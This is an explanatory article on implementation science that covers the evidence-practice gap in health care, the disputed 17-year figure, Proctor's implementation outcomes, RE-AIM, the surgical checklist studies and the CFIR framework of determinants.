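# Implementation science: how proven methods get adopted, and what its tools could show about AI safety practice

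## What is implementation science, and what gap does it try to close?

Implementation science is the study of how to get methods that research has shown to work into ordinary use. It developed in health care, where a treatment can do well in trials and still reach only some of the patients it would help, and most of its evidence still comes from clinics and hospitals. The usual definition describes it as the scientific study of ways to get clinicians and organisations to use research findings, and other practices with evidence behind them, systematically in everyday work, so that health services improve. It comes from Eccles and Mittman (2006), *Welcome to Implementation Science*, the editorial that opened the journal *Implementation Science*. They argued that research cannot improve health until professionals and organisations act on it, which they do unevenly across settings, specialities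 and countries.

The word "implementation" can mislead readers from computing, where implementing an algorithm means writing the software for it. In implementation science, the software, drug or procedure already exists, and the question is whether people use it. Having two meanings for the word makes literature searches unreliable, according to *Artificial Intelligence Implementation in Healthcare*, a review of what hinders and helps the use of AI in medicine.

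### Where the field came from

This worry is much older than the field's name. Wilson and Kislov (2022), in *Implementation Science*, a short book from Cambridge University Press, ask whether the field is a science and answer "Not really". They call the term a publishing construct, because a search of PubMed, the main index of medical research, finds no use of it before the journal of the same name appeared. But in the 1930s Glover had already shown that tonsillectomy rates differed widely across England and Wales, and argued that surgeons too often operated without adequate cause. Lembcke later pioneered audit and feedback, which means measuring clinicians' work against criteria fixed in advance and showing them the results.

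Sociologists approached the problem by studying how new ideas spread. In the 1950s, James Coleman and colleagues interviewed doctors in Illinois 15 months after the antibiotic tetracycline came on the market. Doctors with close ties to their colleagues seemed to have learned about the drug from one another, while isolated doctors relied on journals and salesmen. Everett Rogers, the best-known theorist of how innovations spread, reported that later analysis gave more weight to advertising and salesmen than Coleman had. The study still suggested that enlisting respected colleagues could help spread a practice.

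Evidence-based medicine made this urgent. From the late 1980s its supporters developed systems for reviewing research and turning it into clinical guidelines, which are written recommendations to doctors based on the evidence. The United States set up an agency for the purpose in 1989, and Britain founded its national guideline body, NICE, in 1999. Meanwhile, Jonathan Lomas and colleagues in Canada recognised that guidelines alone were unlikely to change what doctors did, and researchers in the United States and Europe had begun to test ways of getting prescribers and family doctors to follow them. Wilson and Kislov see this work as the direct ancestor of implementation science.

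Quality improvement, also often named as an origin of implementation science, is closer to a neighbouring field. *Bridging the Silos* (Nilsen, Thor and colleagues, 2022) traces it to Walter Shewhart, a physicist who developed statistical tools for a telephone hardware factory in the 1920s and 1930s. Health care took up his methods in earnest in the late 1980s. A quality improvement team typically starts from a local process that is slow, unsafe or wasteful and changes it in measured cycles, whereas an implementation researcher starts from a method with evidence behind it and asks why people are not using it. The two groups use many of the same remedies, and both describe their problem as a gap between actual and ideal care, yet Nilsen and colleagues found that they had worked largely separately.

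### Measuring the gap

The evidence-practice gap is the difference between what research shows to work and what is done in ordinary practice. The best-known attempt to measure it is *The Quality of Health Care Delivered to Adults in the United States* (McGlynn, Asch and colleagues, 2003). The researchers telephoned a random sample of adults in 12 metropolitan areas between 1998 and 2000 and obtained medical records covering two years of care for 6,712 of them. Doctors at RAND, the research institute that ran the study, had drawn up indicators of good care from national guidelines and the medical literature. Panels of nine specialists rated each indicator from 1 to 9 for validity, and the team kept only those with a median of 7 or more. That left 439 indicators for 30 conditions and preventive care, such as whether smokers are advised to quit every year and whether patients with a broken hip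 get antibiotics on the day of the repair.

Trained nurses read the records and marked which indicators applied to each patient and whether the care had followed. The score is a ratio:

share of recommended care received = times the care was delivered ÷ times a patient was eligible for it

The patients qualified for some item of care 98,649 times and, after weighting, received 54.9 per cent of the recommended care. The rates for preventive, acute and chronic care were all within two points of that, but rates for individual conditions varied widely. People with cataracts received 78.7 per cent of recommended care, and people with alcohol dependence received 10.5 per cent. Patients received 73.4 per cent of the care that needed a visit or a procedure, but only 18.3 per cent of the counselling and education. Only 45 per cent of heart attack patients got beta-blockers, which cut the risk of death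 by 13 per cent in the first week and by 23 per cent over the long term. McGlynn and colleagues found much more underuse than overuse. Patients missed 46.3 per cent of the care they should have had, while unnecessary and potentially harmful care came to 11.3 per cent.

The 54.9 per cent figure may be too high or too low. The final sample held 37 per cent of the eligible adults, and those who took part used more health care than those who refused, so underuse may be worse than estimated. But medical records also omit some of the care that patients receive. Only 15 per cent of elderly participants had a flu vaccination noted in any chart, yet 85 per cent said they had received one. The team used such interview answers to correct part of the shortfall. McGlynn and colleagues estimated that another method of collecting data might have raised their scores by as much as ten points, which would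 still leave about a third of recommended care undelivered.

In an editorial response reported in The Gray Sheet's *NEJM quality of care*, Earl Steinberg of Johns Hopkins University warned against concluding from this figure that a typical adult has a 50-50 chance of adequate care for a given condition. The ratio pools items of care across patients and diseases, and a patient's actual odds depend heavily on their condition.

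Later studies have used different measures, so their results cannot be compared directly to show a trend. In *Disparities in receipt of recommended care among younger versus older medicare beneficiaries*, which covers 2001 to 2008, patients in Medicare, the American public insurance for older and disabled people, received 72.1 per cent of recommended care. In England, *Self reported receipt of care consistent with 32 quality indicators*, a survey of adults aged 50 or more, produced results that its researchers judged similar to the American 55 per cent. Braithwaite, Glasziou and Westbrook (2020), in *The three numbers you need to know about healthcare*, put the share of care in line with guidelines at about 60 per cent, based on large studies in the United States, England and Australia, and argued that it had barely changed in three decades. That is a reasonable summary, but it combines studies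 of different patients and indicators.

Using the same measures every year gives a cleaner test of change. Levine, Linder and Landon (2016) applied the same 39 measures of outpatient care to a yearly national survey of between 20,679 and 26,509 American adults from 2002 to 2013. They grouped the measures into nine scores, and Medical Xpress' *Did quality of outpatient care change from 2002 to 2013?* (2016) summarised the results. Four scores improved, including recommended medical treatment (36 to 42 per cent) and recommended counselling (43 to 50). Two got worse, including avoidance of inappropriate antibiotics, which fell from 50 to 44 per cent of cases. Three did not change, including diabetes care at 68 per cent. In an invited commentary carried in The Hospitalist's *Limitations in study methodology*, McGlynn objected, among other things, that the measures had not been chosen for their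 importance. Even so, such mixed results after a decade of effort are hard to read as a gap closing.

The strictest measure is the share of people who received every service recommended for them. The US Office of Disease Prevention and Health Promotion (ODPHP) tracks this for high-priority preventive services among adults aged 35 and over. The share was 8.5 per cent in 2015 and 7.2 per cent in 2022, which the office classes as little or no detectable change. An all-or-nothing score is bound to be low, because a patient who misses one service out of ten counts the same as a patient who misses all ten. The gap between 7.2 per cent and McGlynn's 54.9 per cent is therefore not evidence that care collapsed.

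### The seventeen years

Writers who want to justify implementation science seldom quote these shares. Instead, they quote the claim that research takes 17 years to reach practice. The number comes from a 2000 book chapter by Andrew Balas and Suzanne Boren, which *Does the “17-year gap” tell the right story about implementation science?* (Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti, 2025) re-examines.

Balas and Boren averaged earlier studies of how long evidence took to move into practice and got 17 years, though the studies covered different specialities and defined arrival in practice differently. They also made their own estimate, using landmark studies in nine clinical areas and checking how widely doctors were using each finding some years later. Use had grown by an average of 3.2 percentage points a year, a pace at which a finding takes 15.6 years to reach half of eligible patients (50 ÷ 3.2).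 They assigned 6.3 of those years to getting the finding into reviews, papers and textbooks, and the remaining 9.3 to getting it from there into practice.

So their own estimate was 15.6 years to reach 50 per cent use. The same data would have given about 9 years for a threshold of 30 per cent, or about 25 years for 80 per cent. They also assumed that uptake rises in a straight line from zero, whereas research on diffusion usually finds that it starts slowly, speeds up and then slows again.

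Zoë Morris, Steven Wooding and Jonathan Grant raised a wider objection in their 2011 review, *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*. They found 23 papers that quantified delays in turning health research into treatments, but few were comparable because they used different start and end points and measured different things in between. More than one arrived at 17 years while timing different parts of the process, so the agreement that makes the figure seem reliable is partly coincidence. Morris and colleagues concluded that such numbers were of limited use for shortening the delay because they do not show where the time goes.

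The 17-year figure remains popular despite this. By April 2025 other articles had cited Balas and Boren 2,237 times. Thomson and colleagues read the 135 English-language articles from 2024 and early 2025 that did so, and found that 77 repeated the figure and another 28 used the chapter to show that implementation takes too long. *Built to meet the moment*, a March 2026 feature from Washington University in St. Louis about its own implementation researchers, says that only 14 per cent of research enters routine practice, in up to 17 years, and attributes the finding to "an often-cited 2011 study". The 14 per cent also goes back to Balas and Boren.

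Thomson and colleagues want the field to stop using the 17-year figure. Besides criticizing the weak citation behind it, they argue that a figure from 2000 predates social media, the main implementation frameworks, and the staff and institutions that now support implementation. They add that nobody has established the right pace. Fast adoption suits a low-risk method with strong evidence, but the early use of ivermectin against COVID-19 showed the danger of moving too quickly. They also object that the number makes a contested and political process look like a simple delay. Their argument about the figure's age is the weakest, since they offer no newer measurement and the changes since 2000 may not have shortened the delay. Their argument about pace is stronger, because a delay is only a fault if the evidence was good enough to act on at the start. The case for the field doesn't need the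 17-year figure, because it can rest on the shares of recommended care that patients receive, which are direct counts with visible flaws.

### Four things that readers confuse

Discussions of the gap most often go wrong because people use one word for several things. In 2020, Geoffrey Curran, an American implementation researcher, proposed a deliberately simple vocabulary. He distinguished "the thing", which works, from what one does to help people and places do the thing. Hand washing in a hospital illustrates this distinction and two other ideas it needs.

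The innovation is the practice being adopted, in this case staff cleaning their hands before and after they touch a patient. It can be an old practice like hand washing, as long as research supports it and the ward does not yet do it reliably.

An implementation strategy is an activity meant to get the innovation used. To get staff to clean their hands, the hospital might train its nurses, put up reminders, or have someone watch a ward for a week and report back how often staff did so. These activities protect patients only if staff then clean their hands. A hospital that reports how many posters it has hung is describing its strategy, which doesn't show whether staff are cleaning their hands.

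Determinants are the factors that hinder or help adoption. Wilson and Kislov sort them by where they lie, and a single hospital ward can have every kind. The alcohol hand rub stings cracked skin, which is a property of the innovation. The dispenser hangs by the door rather than by the bed. The senior consultant never uses it, and the juniors notice. Nobody has paid for training time. Outside the building, an inspectorate may or may not check. Determinants exist before anyone intervenes, and a strategy is a response to them, such as moving the dispenser closer to the bed.

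Confusing implementation outcomes with patient outcomes is a major source of trouble. An implementation outcome measures how far staff have adopted and delivered an innovation, such as the share of occasions on which they cleaned their hands. A patient outcome measures whether patients benefited, in this case by the number of infections. Implementation outcomes can improve while patient outcomes stay the same.

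Whether something is an innovation or an implementation strategy depends on its role in a project, and that role can change. Suppose trials show that electronic reminders, used as a strategy, increase hand washing, and a health authority then wants all its hospitals to install them. The reminder system is now the innovation, and the authority needs a strategy for getting hospitals to adopt it.

### Five kinds of theory

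Researchers have produced dozens of theories, models and frameworks for thinking about these four things, and it is hard to tell from their names what each is for. *Making sense of implementation theories, models and frameworks*, a 2015 paper by Per Nilsen of Linköping University in Sweden, sorts them into five kinds. The table shows the question each kind answers and where the best-known examples fit.

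| Kind | Question it answers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Process model | Which steps lead from research to routine use? | Knowledge-to-Action |
| Determinant framework | What hinders or helps the use of the innovation? | Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research (CFIR); Theoretical Domains Framework |
| Classic theory | How does change come about, according to psychology, sociology or organisation studies? | Diffusion of Innovations |
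| Implementation theory | How does change come about, according to theories that implementation researchers built or adapted? | COM-B; Normalization Process Theory; organisational readiness for change |
| Evaluation framework | What should one measure to judge whether implementation succeeded? | RE-AIM; the implementation outcomes taxonomy |

A determinant framework (the second row) is a checklist. It can help a hospital discover that its dispensers are in the wrong place and that its consultants set a bad example, but it does not explain how these problems affect a nurse's behaviour or which to tackle first. For that, the hospital needs a theory of how behaviour changes (the fourth row).

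## How is uptake measured separately from whether the treatment works?

A hospital could judge its hand-washing campaign by how often staff clean their hands, whether they like the alcohol rub, whether every ward has it, what the campaign cost, or whether anyone still uses the rub a year later. A campaign can do well on some of these measures and badly on others, and for a long time implementation researchers had no shared names for them. Many looked only at whether patients got better and inferred from that how the rollout had gone.

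In 2011 Enola Proctor, a social work researcher at Washington University in St. Louis, and her colleagues sorted the measures into eight implementation outcomes. Most researchers now use either this taxonomy or RE-AIM, an older scheme from health promotion.

### Eight implementation outcomes

Proctor's group reviewed how studies of health and mental health care had used each term, and chose a definition where usage conflicted. They called the result a working taxonomy and expected others to add to it.

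| Outcome | What it measures | Whom it is measured on | When it matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptability | How agreeable or satisfactory people find the innovation | Staff and patients | Throughout |
| Appropriateness | How well the innovation seems to fit the setting, the people or the problem | Staff, patients, organisation | Before the decision to adopt |
| Feasibility | How far a given setting can carry the innovation out | Staff, organisation | During adoption |
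| Adoption | The intention, decision or first attempt to use the innovation | Staff, organisation | Early to middle |
| Fidelity | How closely delivery matches what the designers intended | Individual staff | Early to middle |
| Cost | What the implementation effort costs | Staff or organisation | Throughout |
| Penetration | How far the innovation has spread among eligible patients or staff | Organisation | Middle to late |
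| Sustainability | How far the innovation stays part of routine operations | Managers, organisation | Late |

Acceptability, appropriateness and feasibility are the hardest to tell apart, and Proctor's group found studies that used the words interchangeably. A nurse can agree that alcohol rub suits her ward but dislike it because it stings, so she finds it appropriate but not acceptable. Another ward may find the rub acceptable and appropriate but have no money for dispensers, so using it there isn't feasible.

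According to *Ten years of implementation outcomes research* (Proctor, Bunger and colleagues, 2023), Lyon and Bruns later grouped these three as "perceptual" outcomes and called adoption, fidelity and penetration "behavioural". The difference matters because staff can approve of a practice on a questionnaire and never carry it out.

Fidelity usually has three parts: whether staff follow the protocol, how much of the programme they deliver, and how well they deliver it. Watching staff or coding recordings of their sessions gives the best evidence, but it takes too long for a study of many clinics, so researchers often rely on what staff report about themselves. Penetration is a ratio:

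penetration = eligible patients who receive the innovation ÷ all eligible patients

McGlynn's 54.9 per cent is a similar ratio, pooled over hundreds of practices. Researchers can also calculate penetration for staff by dividing the number who deliver a treatment by the number trained or expected to deliver it. The two versions can differ a lot. If every nurse on a ward uses the rub on only some of her patients, penetration among staff is 100 per cent, but many patients still go without.

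Cost depends on the innovation, the strategy for introducing it, and the place where people use it. An automated reminder system may cost less to introduce than a talking therapy whose therapists need continuing supervision. The same therapy costs more to run in a large hospital than in a single doctor's office.

The outcomes worth measuring change over the course of a rollout. Feasibility matters when a clinic first tries something new but not once the practice is routine, and sustainability cannot be observed until well into the rollout or after it. Proctor's group proposed, as a hypothesis for others to test, that some outcomes might be early signals of others. For instance, if acceptability rose for several months and penetration then followed, a manager could use acceptability to anticipate penetration.

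### Bad treatment or bad delivery?

Proctor's group placed these eight outcomes ahead of two other kinds. Service outcomes describe whether an organisation's care is safe, effective, centred on patients, timely, efficient and fair. Patient outcomes, which they called client outcomes, include symptoms, functioning and satisfaction. The order rests on the claim that patients cannot benefit from a treatment that staff do not deliver.

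This makes a disappointing result ambiguous. Suppose that a therapy for depression did well in trials but produces no improvement when 20 community clinics adopt it. The therapy may not work for the patients these clinics see, which Proctor's group called intervention failure. Or the therapists may have left out half of the sessions, which they called implementation failure. The clinics should drop the therapy in the first case and train their therapists in the second. In *Conceptualizing outcomes for use with the Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research (CFIR)*, Damschroder, Reardon and colleagues (2022) call it a "Type III" error when evaluators blame an innovation for the effects of poor delivery.

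Measuring fidelity narrows the possible explanations for a result. If therapists delivered the sessions as designed and patients did not improve, that counts against the therapy in this setting. If they delivered few of the sessions, the result provides little evidence about the therapy. If patients improved despite poor delivery, something other than the therapy may have helped them.

Anyone attached to a treatment can misuse this distinction by blaming every bad result on poor delivery. The distinction supports conclusions about whether the treatment works only if someone other than the providers measures delivery and the researchers decide in advance how much delivery is enough.

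### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items that an operating team goes through aloud at set points in an operation, such as confirming the patient's identity and the site of the cut. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, studied its introduction between October 2007 and September 2008 in eight hospitals in eight cities, including Toronto, London, New Delhi and Ifakara in Tanzania. They compared patients who had surgery before its introduction with those who had surgery after it. Psych Safety, a website that summarises safety research, gives the numbers as 3,733 before and 3,955 after.

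After the checklist was introduced, deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent of patients, and major complications from 11.0 to 7.0 per cent. The improvement held when the researchers analysed rich and poor sites separately. But the study had no comparison hospitals without the checklist, so the improvement could have come from something else that changed at the same time.

The United Kingdom, Ireland, Jordan and the Philippines had already set up national checklist programmes when the study was published, according to Harvard Gazette's *Surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications by more than one third* (2009). Atul Gawande, the study's senior author, told the Gazette that there should be "no time wasted" in introducing checklists.

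Ontario later encouraged all its hospitals to adopt a surgical safety checklist, which let researchers repeat the before-and-after comparison across a whole province. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) asked every acute care hospital when it had started using a checklist. They then used administrative health records to compare deaths, complications, length of stay, readmissions and emergency visits in the three months before and after that date. The 101 hospitals performed 109,341 operations in the first period and, according to NEJM Journal Watch, more than 100,000 in the second.

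Patient Safety Solutions, a consultancy's newsletter, reported that Ontario's complication rate went from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent and its rate of deaths within 30 days from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, and that neither change was statistically significant. The study was too large to have missed an effect like the 36 per cent reduction in complications in the eight hospitals. A reduction of that size would have taken Ontario's complication rate to about 2.5 per cent, or roughly 1,500 fewer complications for the same number of operations. The observed change amounts to about 44 fewer.

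Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health, who wrote the editorial accompanying the Ontario study, doubted that the hospitals had really used the checklist. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* summarised his objection in its title. He read Ontario as an implementation failure, in which hospitals had formally adopted the checklist and reported full compliance, but many teams were not carrying it out.

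That is plausible, but the study cannot settle it. In the taxonomy's terms, Urbach's team had a date of adoption for each hospital but no independent measure of fidelity or penetration, such as an observer's count of which items each surgical team went through. Three months is also early. If a practice takes longer than that to spread through a hospital, many patients in the "after" group would have had surgery much as before.

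One problem with Leape's explanation is that the eight hospitals in the 2009 study did not follow every item either, as Patient Safety Solutions points out, and their patients still did much better. If patchy use was enough there, it should have achieved something in Ontario. One possible explanation is that the gains came from a change in how surgical teams worked together, which accompanied the checklist in a closely supported project but did not follow from a provincial policy. Another is that part of the 2009 improvement would have happened without the checklist. Ontario's patients also started with much lower rates of death and complications, which left less room for improvement, although the two studies collected their data differently and the 2009 result held in the richer hospitals too.

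So the two studies leave it unclear whether the checklist works when teams use it properly or does little by itself. Some trial designs avoid this problem by measuring delivery and patient outcomes together.

### What researchers measure and what they neglect

Proctor and several colleagues went back ten years later to see what researchers had done with the taxonomy. They screened 1,346 records that cited the 2011 paper and found 400 studies that had measured at least one of the eight outcomes. Proctor and colleagues counted how many studies covered each:

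| Outcome | Share of the 400 studies |
|---|---|
| Acceptability | 52.1% |
| Fidelity | 39.3% |
| Feasibility | 38.6% |
| Adoption | 26.5% |
| Appropriateness | 21.8% |
| Penetration | 16.0% |
| Sustainability | 15.8% |
| Cost | 7.8% |

The review concluded that this literature shows more about which innovations people like than about how many patients those innovations reach. Health officials deciding whether to fund a programme need to know its cost and penetration, which are two of the three outcomes researchers measure least.

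Most of the studies were also descriptive. Two-thirds used observational designs, and only one of the 63 studies of sustainability ran an experiment. Of the 400 studies, only 56 examined an implementation outcome in relation to a strategy meant to improve it, and only 22 examined whether an implementation outcome was associated with a clinical one. The field has therefore seldom tested the assumption behind the taxonomy's order, that better uptake leads to better health. The review covers only studies that cited the 2011 paper, so it misses work that used RE-AIM or other schemes, and the field's record may be somewhat better than these counts suggest.

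Acceptability leads partly because it is easy to measure. In 2017 Bryan Weiner and colleagues published short scales for acceptability, appropriateness and feasibility, each with four statements that staff rate from "completely disagree" to "completely agree". Staff can answer all twelve in a few minutes. Many researchers had written their own questions without checking whether these measured anything consistently, and the scales gave them a common instrument. Weiner's group presented the three qualities as possible predictors of adoption, so a high score before a rollout is a reason to expect uptake, but a study still has to count who used the innovation.

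An acceptability score means little if the reader cannot tell whether it refers to a new therapy, the training course that introduces it, or both. *Six practical recommendations for improved implementation outcomes reporting* therefore advises researchers to define each outcome and keep to the definition, to name "the thing" they are measuring it for, and to state who supplies the data and at what level.

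### RE-AIM and the arithmetic of losses

Russell Glasgow, Thomas Vogt and Shawn Boles published RE-AIM in 1999 as a framework for judging the public health impact of health promotion programmes. RE-AIM stands for reach, effectiveness, adoption, implementation and maintenance, each of which can be written roughly as a fraction. Proctor's taxonomy separates uptake from the effect on patients, but RE-AIM evaluates them together because a programme's effect on a population depends on both.

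| Dimension | Numerator | Denominator | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | People who take part | All eligible people | Individual |
| Effectiveness | Participants who benefit because of the programme | All participants | Individual |
| Adoption | Settings and staff that start the programme | All settings and staff that could have started it | Setting and staff |
| Implementation | Parts of the programme that staff deliver as designed | All parts in the protocol | Setting |
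| Maintenance | Settings still running the programme; people whose change lasts six months or more after treatment | Settings that started it; people who took part | Setting and individual |

The fractions simplify the definitions. Effectiveness also includes harms, quality of life and economic effects, and many benefits, such as lower blood pressure, vary in degree. The definitions of reach and adoption also require the absolute number of those who took part and how representative they were. A programme that reaches 40 per cent of smokers, nearly all of them well-off, has a different value from one that reaches 40 per cent of smokers in every income group.

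A programme's reach is the share of all eligible people who take part in it. A clinic may report that 80 of the 100 people on its stop-smoking course finished it, but if 2,000 of its patients smoke, the course has reached 5 per cent of them. Multiplying reach by effectiveness changes how programmes compare. An intensive course that helps 30 per cent of participants to quit, and reaches 5 per cent of smokers, gets 1.5 per cent of all smokers to quit. A brief talk with a doctor that helps only 10 per cent of those who receive it, but reaches 40 per cent of smokers, gets 4 per cent to quit.

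Losses at several steps accumulate quickly. Imagine a region with 64,000 smokers and a programme that could, in principle, help all of them to quit for good. Half of the clinics adopt it, which leaves 32,000 smokers with access. In those clinics half of the nurses agree to run it, leaving 16,000. Half of their patients take part (8,000), and half of these receive the programme as designed (4,000). Half of that group quit (2,000), and half of the quitters are still not smoking a year later. The region ends up with 1,000 former smokers, or 1.6 per cent of the possible benefit:

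0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0156

None of the six rates looks disastrous, and most programme managers would be pleased if half of all clinics took part. Because the steps multiply, doubling any one rate doubles the result. If researchers improved the programme until everyone who properly received it quit, the benefit would rise only to 3.1 per cent. The region would gain just as much by persuading the other half of the clinics to join, if they performed as well as the first half. Money should therefore go to whichever step is cheapest to improve, which may not be the treatment.

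The calculation holds only under conditions that real programmes often don't meet. Each percentage has to describe the people left after the previous step. If the half of clinics that adopted the programme were the big ones, with 70 per cent of the region's smokers, 44,800 people would have access instead of 32,000. Multiplying rates from separate studies can therefore give a result that is too high or too low. The example also ignores partial delivery, although a smoker who attends half of the sessions may still quit. It counts only people who quit because of the programme, and a real evaluation needs a comparison group to establish how many there are. It also treats the steps as separate, but they may affect one another. Pressing reluctant clinics to join would raise adoption, but their staff might then deliver the programme badly.

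In 2011, Proctor's group suggested a different formula, in which the success of an implementation effort is a function of the treatment's effectiveness plus its implementation outcomes. A moderately effective treatment that is cheap and popular could then score higher than a highly effective one that is expensive and hard to sustain. They meant the formula to provoke debate. It cannot be right as a literal sum, because an effective treatment that nobody receives would still earn points for effectiveness, whereas multiplication would give it a score of zero. Multiplication suits reach and adoption well, but it is not obvious how to include cost or acceptability.

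RE-AIM's five dimensions measure results but do not explain them, so in 2008 Adrianne Feldstein and Glasgow added a model of context, the Practical, Robust Implementation and Sustainability Model (PRISM). It covers how an organisation and its patients see the programme, the characteristics of both, the environment outside the organisation, and the staff and systems available to keep the programme going. A team that finds low adoption can use PRISM to look for the reasons.

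Glasgow and colleagues reviewed the framework's first 20 years in 2019. By then, their definition of implementation covered fidelity, the changes staff make to a programme and the cost of running it. Their definition of maintenance included the reasons a setting continues, alters or drops a programme.

Researchers who use RE-AIM often report only some of its dimensions. Glasgow's group accepts that a small project may not be able to measure all five, and asks teams to choose deliberately and explain the choice. But an omission can overstate the overall impact, because leaving a step out of the multiplication amounts to assuming that nobody drops out there. In the smoking example, stopping before the one-year follow-up would have doubled the estimated benefit.

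### Fitting the schemes together

Researchers have tried to merge the two popular schemes and the many smaller ones. Balayah, Stavropoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Re-conceptualizing implementation outcomes of health innovations as modes or attributes*, collected 53 publications that defined or refined implementation outcomes and extracted 55 different labels. They compared the definitions, combined labels that meant the same thing, and sorted the resulting set into two groups.

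The core outcomes fall into three "modes". Engagement covers readiness, acceptability, appropriateness, feasibility and the decision to adopt. Active implementation covers use, fidelity and cost. Integration covers whether an innovation becomes part of an organisation's routines and stays in use. Five "attributes" describe how thorough the effort is: its depth within an organisation, its breadth across organisations and populations, its pace, any adaptation, and de-implementation, meaning how far people have given up the old practice. Penetration now counts as a kind of depth, and reach as a kind of breadth.

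Their search found that writers used the same terms to mean different things. Of 16 publications about sustaining an innovation, 14 used "sustainability" for its continued use, while others used it for the capacity to continue. Some writers used "scale-up" for spread within one organisation, and others for expansion to new populations. The proposal also includes entries for failure, covering innovations that nobody adopts, that staff put into practice badly, or that lapse after a good start.

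It is less clear that researchers need the new arrangement. Balayah and colleagues say the modes are conditions rather than stages because projects move back and forth, yet they also describe active implementation as the step that typically follows engagement. They report little or no work on instruments for depth, breadth and de-implementation, so a team adopting the framework would have to develop some of its measures. They also excluded studies of private for-profit organisations, reasoning that implementation outcomes there might be very different.

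Damschroder's group, which maintains the CFIR checklist of possible determinants, had the narrower aim of answering a question its users kept asking: which outcomes were those determinants supposed to explain? Some users had taken outcomes from other frameworks. Of the articles the group reviewed, 19 had paired CFIR with RE-AIM and eight with Proctor's taxonomy. The CFIR Outcomes Addendum maps RE-AIM and Proctor's taxonomy onto each other.

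| Proctor's taxonomy | RE-AIM | CFIR Outcomes Addendum |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptability, appropriateness, feasibility | No equivalent | Antecedent assessments |
| Adoption | Adoption | Adoption |
| Fidelity; penetration among staff | Implementation, in settings | Implementation |
| Sustainability | Maintenance, in settings | Sustainment |
| Penetration among patients | Reach | Innovation outcomes |
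| Patient outcomes | Effectiveness; maintenance, in individuals | Innovation outcomes |
| Cost | Cost, as part of implementation | Depends on how one defines it |

"Adoption" is defined differently in different frameworks. Under Proctor's definition, a hospital that intends to use a checklist already counts towards adoption, whereas in RE-AIM adoption is the share of settings and staff willing to start, out of all those that could.

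Damschroder and colleagues reclassified acceptability, appropriateness and feasibility as antecedent assessments rather than outcomes, because these measures help predict whether people will adopt and deliver an innovation but do not show that anyone has. By that standard, the measure that appears in half of the studies in Proctor's review is not an implementation outcome.

Their classification of reach is more debatable. They count it as an innovation outcome, a category that covers the innovation's impact on the people who receive it, deliver it or decide about it. But patients may stay away because the programme does not appeal to them, or because staff never invited them. In the second case, low reach is a fault in delivery, and counting it as a result of the innovation risks the Type III error that the group warns about.

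Anticipated outcomes also have different names from actual ones. Adoptability is the likelihood that people will decide to use an innovation, implementability that they will deliver it, and sustainability that they will keep delivering it. Adoption, implementation and sustainment are the extent to which they have done so. Determinants predict the anticipated outcomes and explain the actual ones. A hospital that asks its nurses in March whether they expect to be using the new dispensers in a year is measuring sustainability. To measure sustainment, someone has to observe the following March whether the nurses are using them.

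## What in an organisation blocks or helps a new method?

A hospital that counts how often staff use the alcohol rub may find that some wards use it often and others hardly at all, but the count does not show why. To look for reasons, researchers work from a list of possible determinants. One of the most widely used lists is the Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research (CFIR), which has more than 10,000 citations.

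The Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research merges the constructs of earlier theories into one list. Damschroder, Aron and colleagues (2009), in *Fostering implementation of health services research findings into practice*, found that these theories overlapped a good deal but that each lacked constructs which others included. A team that relied on one theory could therefore miss an obstacle that another covered. Rojas Smith, Damschroder and colleagues (2015), in *The Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research*, count 19 theories and frameworks among its sources. A shared list also lets researchers who study different programmes use the same name for the same obstacle.

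Damschroder, Reardon and colleagues (2022) produced the current version of CFIR. They searched 376 articles for comments on the framework, surveyed the articles' authors, and spent about a year and a half revising its list of constructs, as described in *The updated Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research based on user feedback*. CFIR now has 48 constructs and 19 subconstructs in five domains. Domlyn and Reardon (2026), who belong to the team that maintains CFIR, describe its constructs as predicting or explaining outcomes at the level of the organisation. The unit of study is the hospital or the ward, even though the information comes from individuals.

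### The five domains

Each construct is a matter of degree, so a researcher asks how far it holds in a particular place. The table defines some of the main constructs.

| Domain | Construct | The degree to which... |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Evidence base | robust evidence supports the innovation |
| | Relative advantage | it is better than current practice or other available options |
| | Adaptability | people can modify it to fit local needs |
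| | Complexity | it is complicated, for instance in its number of steps |
| Outer setting | Policies and laws | laws, regulations, guidelines or accreditation standards support it |
| | Financing | outside bodies provide money for it |
| | External pressure | campaigns, competitors or performance targets push for it |
| Inner setting | Communications | people share information well |
| | Culture | people share values, beliefs and norms |
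| | Tension for change | the current situation is intolerable |
| | Compatibility | the innovation fits existing workflows and systems |
| | Relative priority | it matters compared with other initiatives |
| | Available resources | money, space and materials are there for it |
| Individuals | Capability | a person has the skills and knowledge for their role |
| | Opportunity | a person has the time, scope and power for it |
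| | Motivation | a person is committed to it |
| Implementation process | Planning | people define roles, steps and goals in advance |
| | Engaging | people attract others to take part |
| | Reflecting and evaluating | people collect and discuss information on how it is going |

An organisation's communications and culture do not depend on what it is trying to adopt, but tension for change, compatibility, relative priority and available resources do. A hospital can therefore rate high on these four for hand washing and low for a weight programme. The same innovation can also rate high on one construct and low on a related one. For example, a ward may find its infection rate intolerable, which creates high tension for change, but hand washing will have low relative priority if the hospital's managers care only about a new computer system that year.

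The individuals domain lists roles as well as characteristics. The roles include senior and middle managers, opinion leaders (people with informal influence), the person leading the rollout, the staff who deliver the innovation, and the people who receive it. For each role, a researcher can ask about capability, opportunity and motivation, characteristics that the 2022 revision took from COM-B, a theory of individual behaviour.

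### From interviews to ratings

*The Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research (CFIR) User Guide* (2025) explains how to run a study with the list. Reardon, Damschroder and colleagues wrote it partly because they kept seeing people misuse CFIR in grant applications and published papers.

A study of what blocks or helps a new method starts with the outcome, whether anticipated or actual. Researchers need a measure of success in both cases, preferably from an outside evaluator, such as administrative records or observations of how closely staff follow the method. Without one, they can collect complaints but cannot tell which problems affect the outcome.

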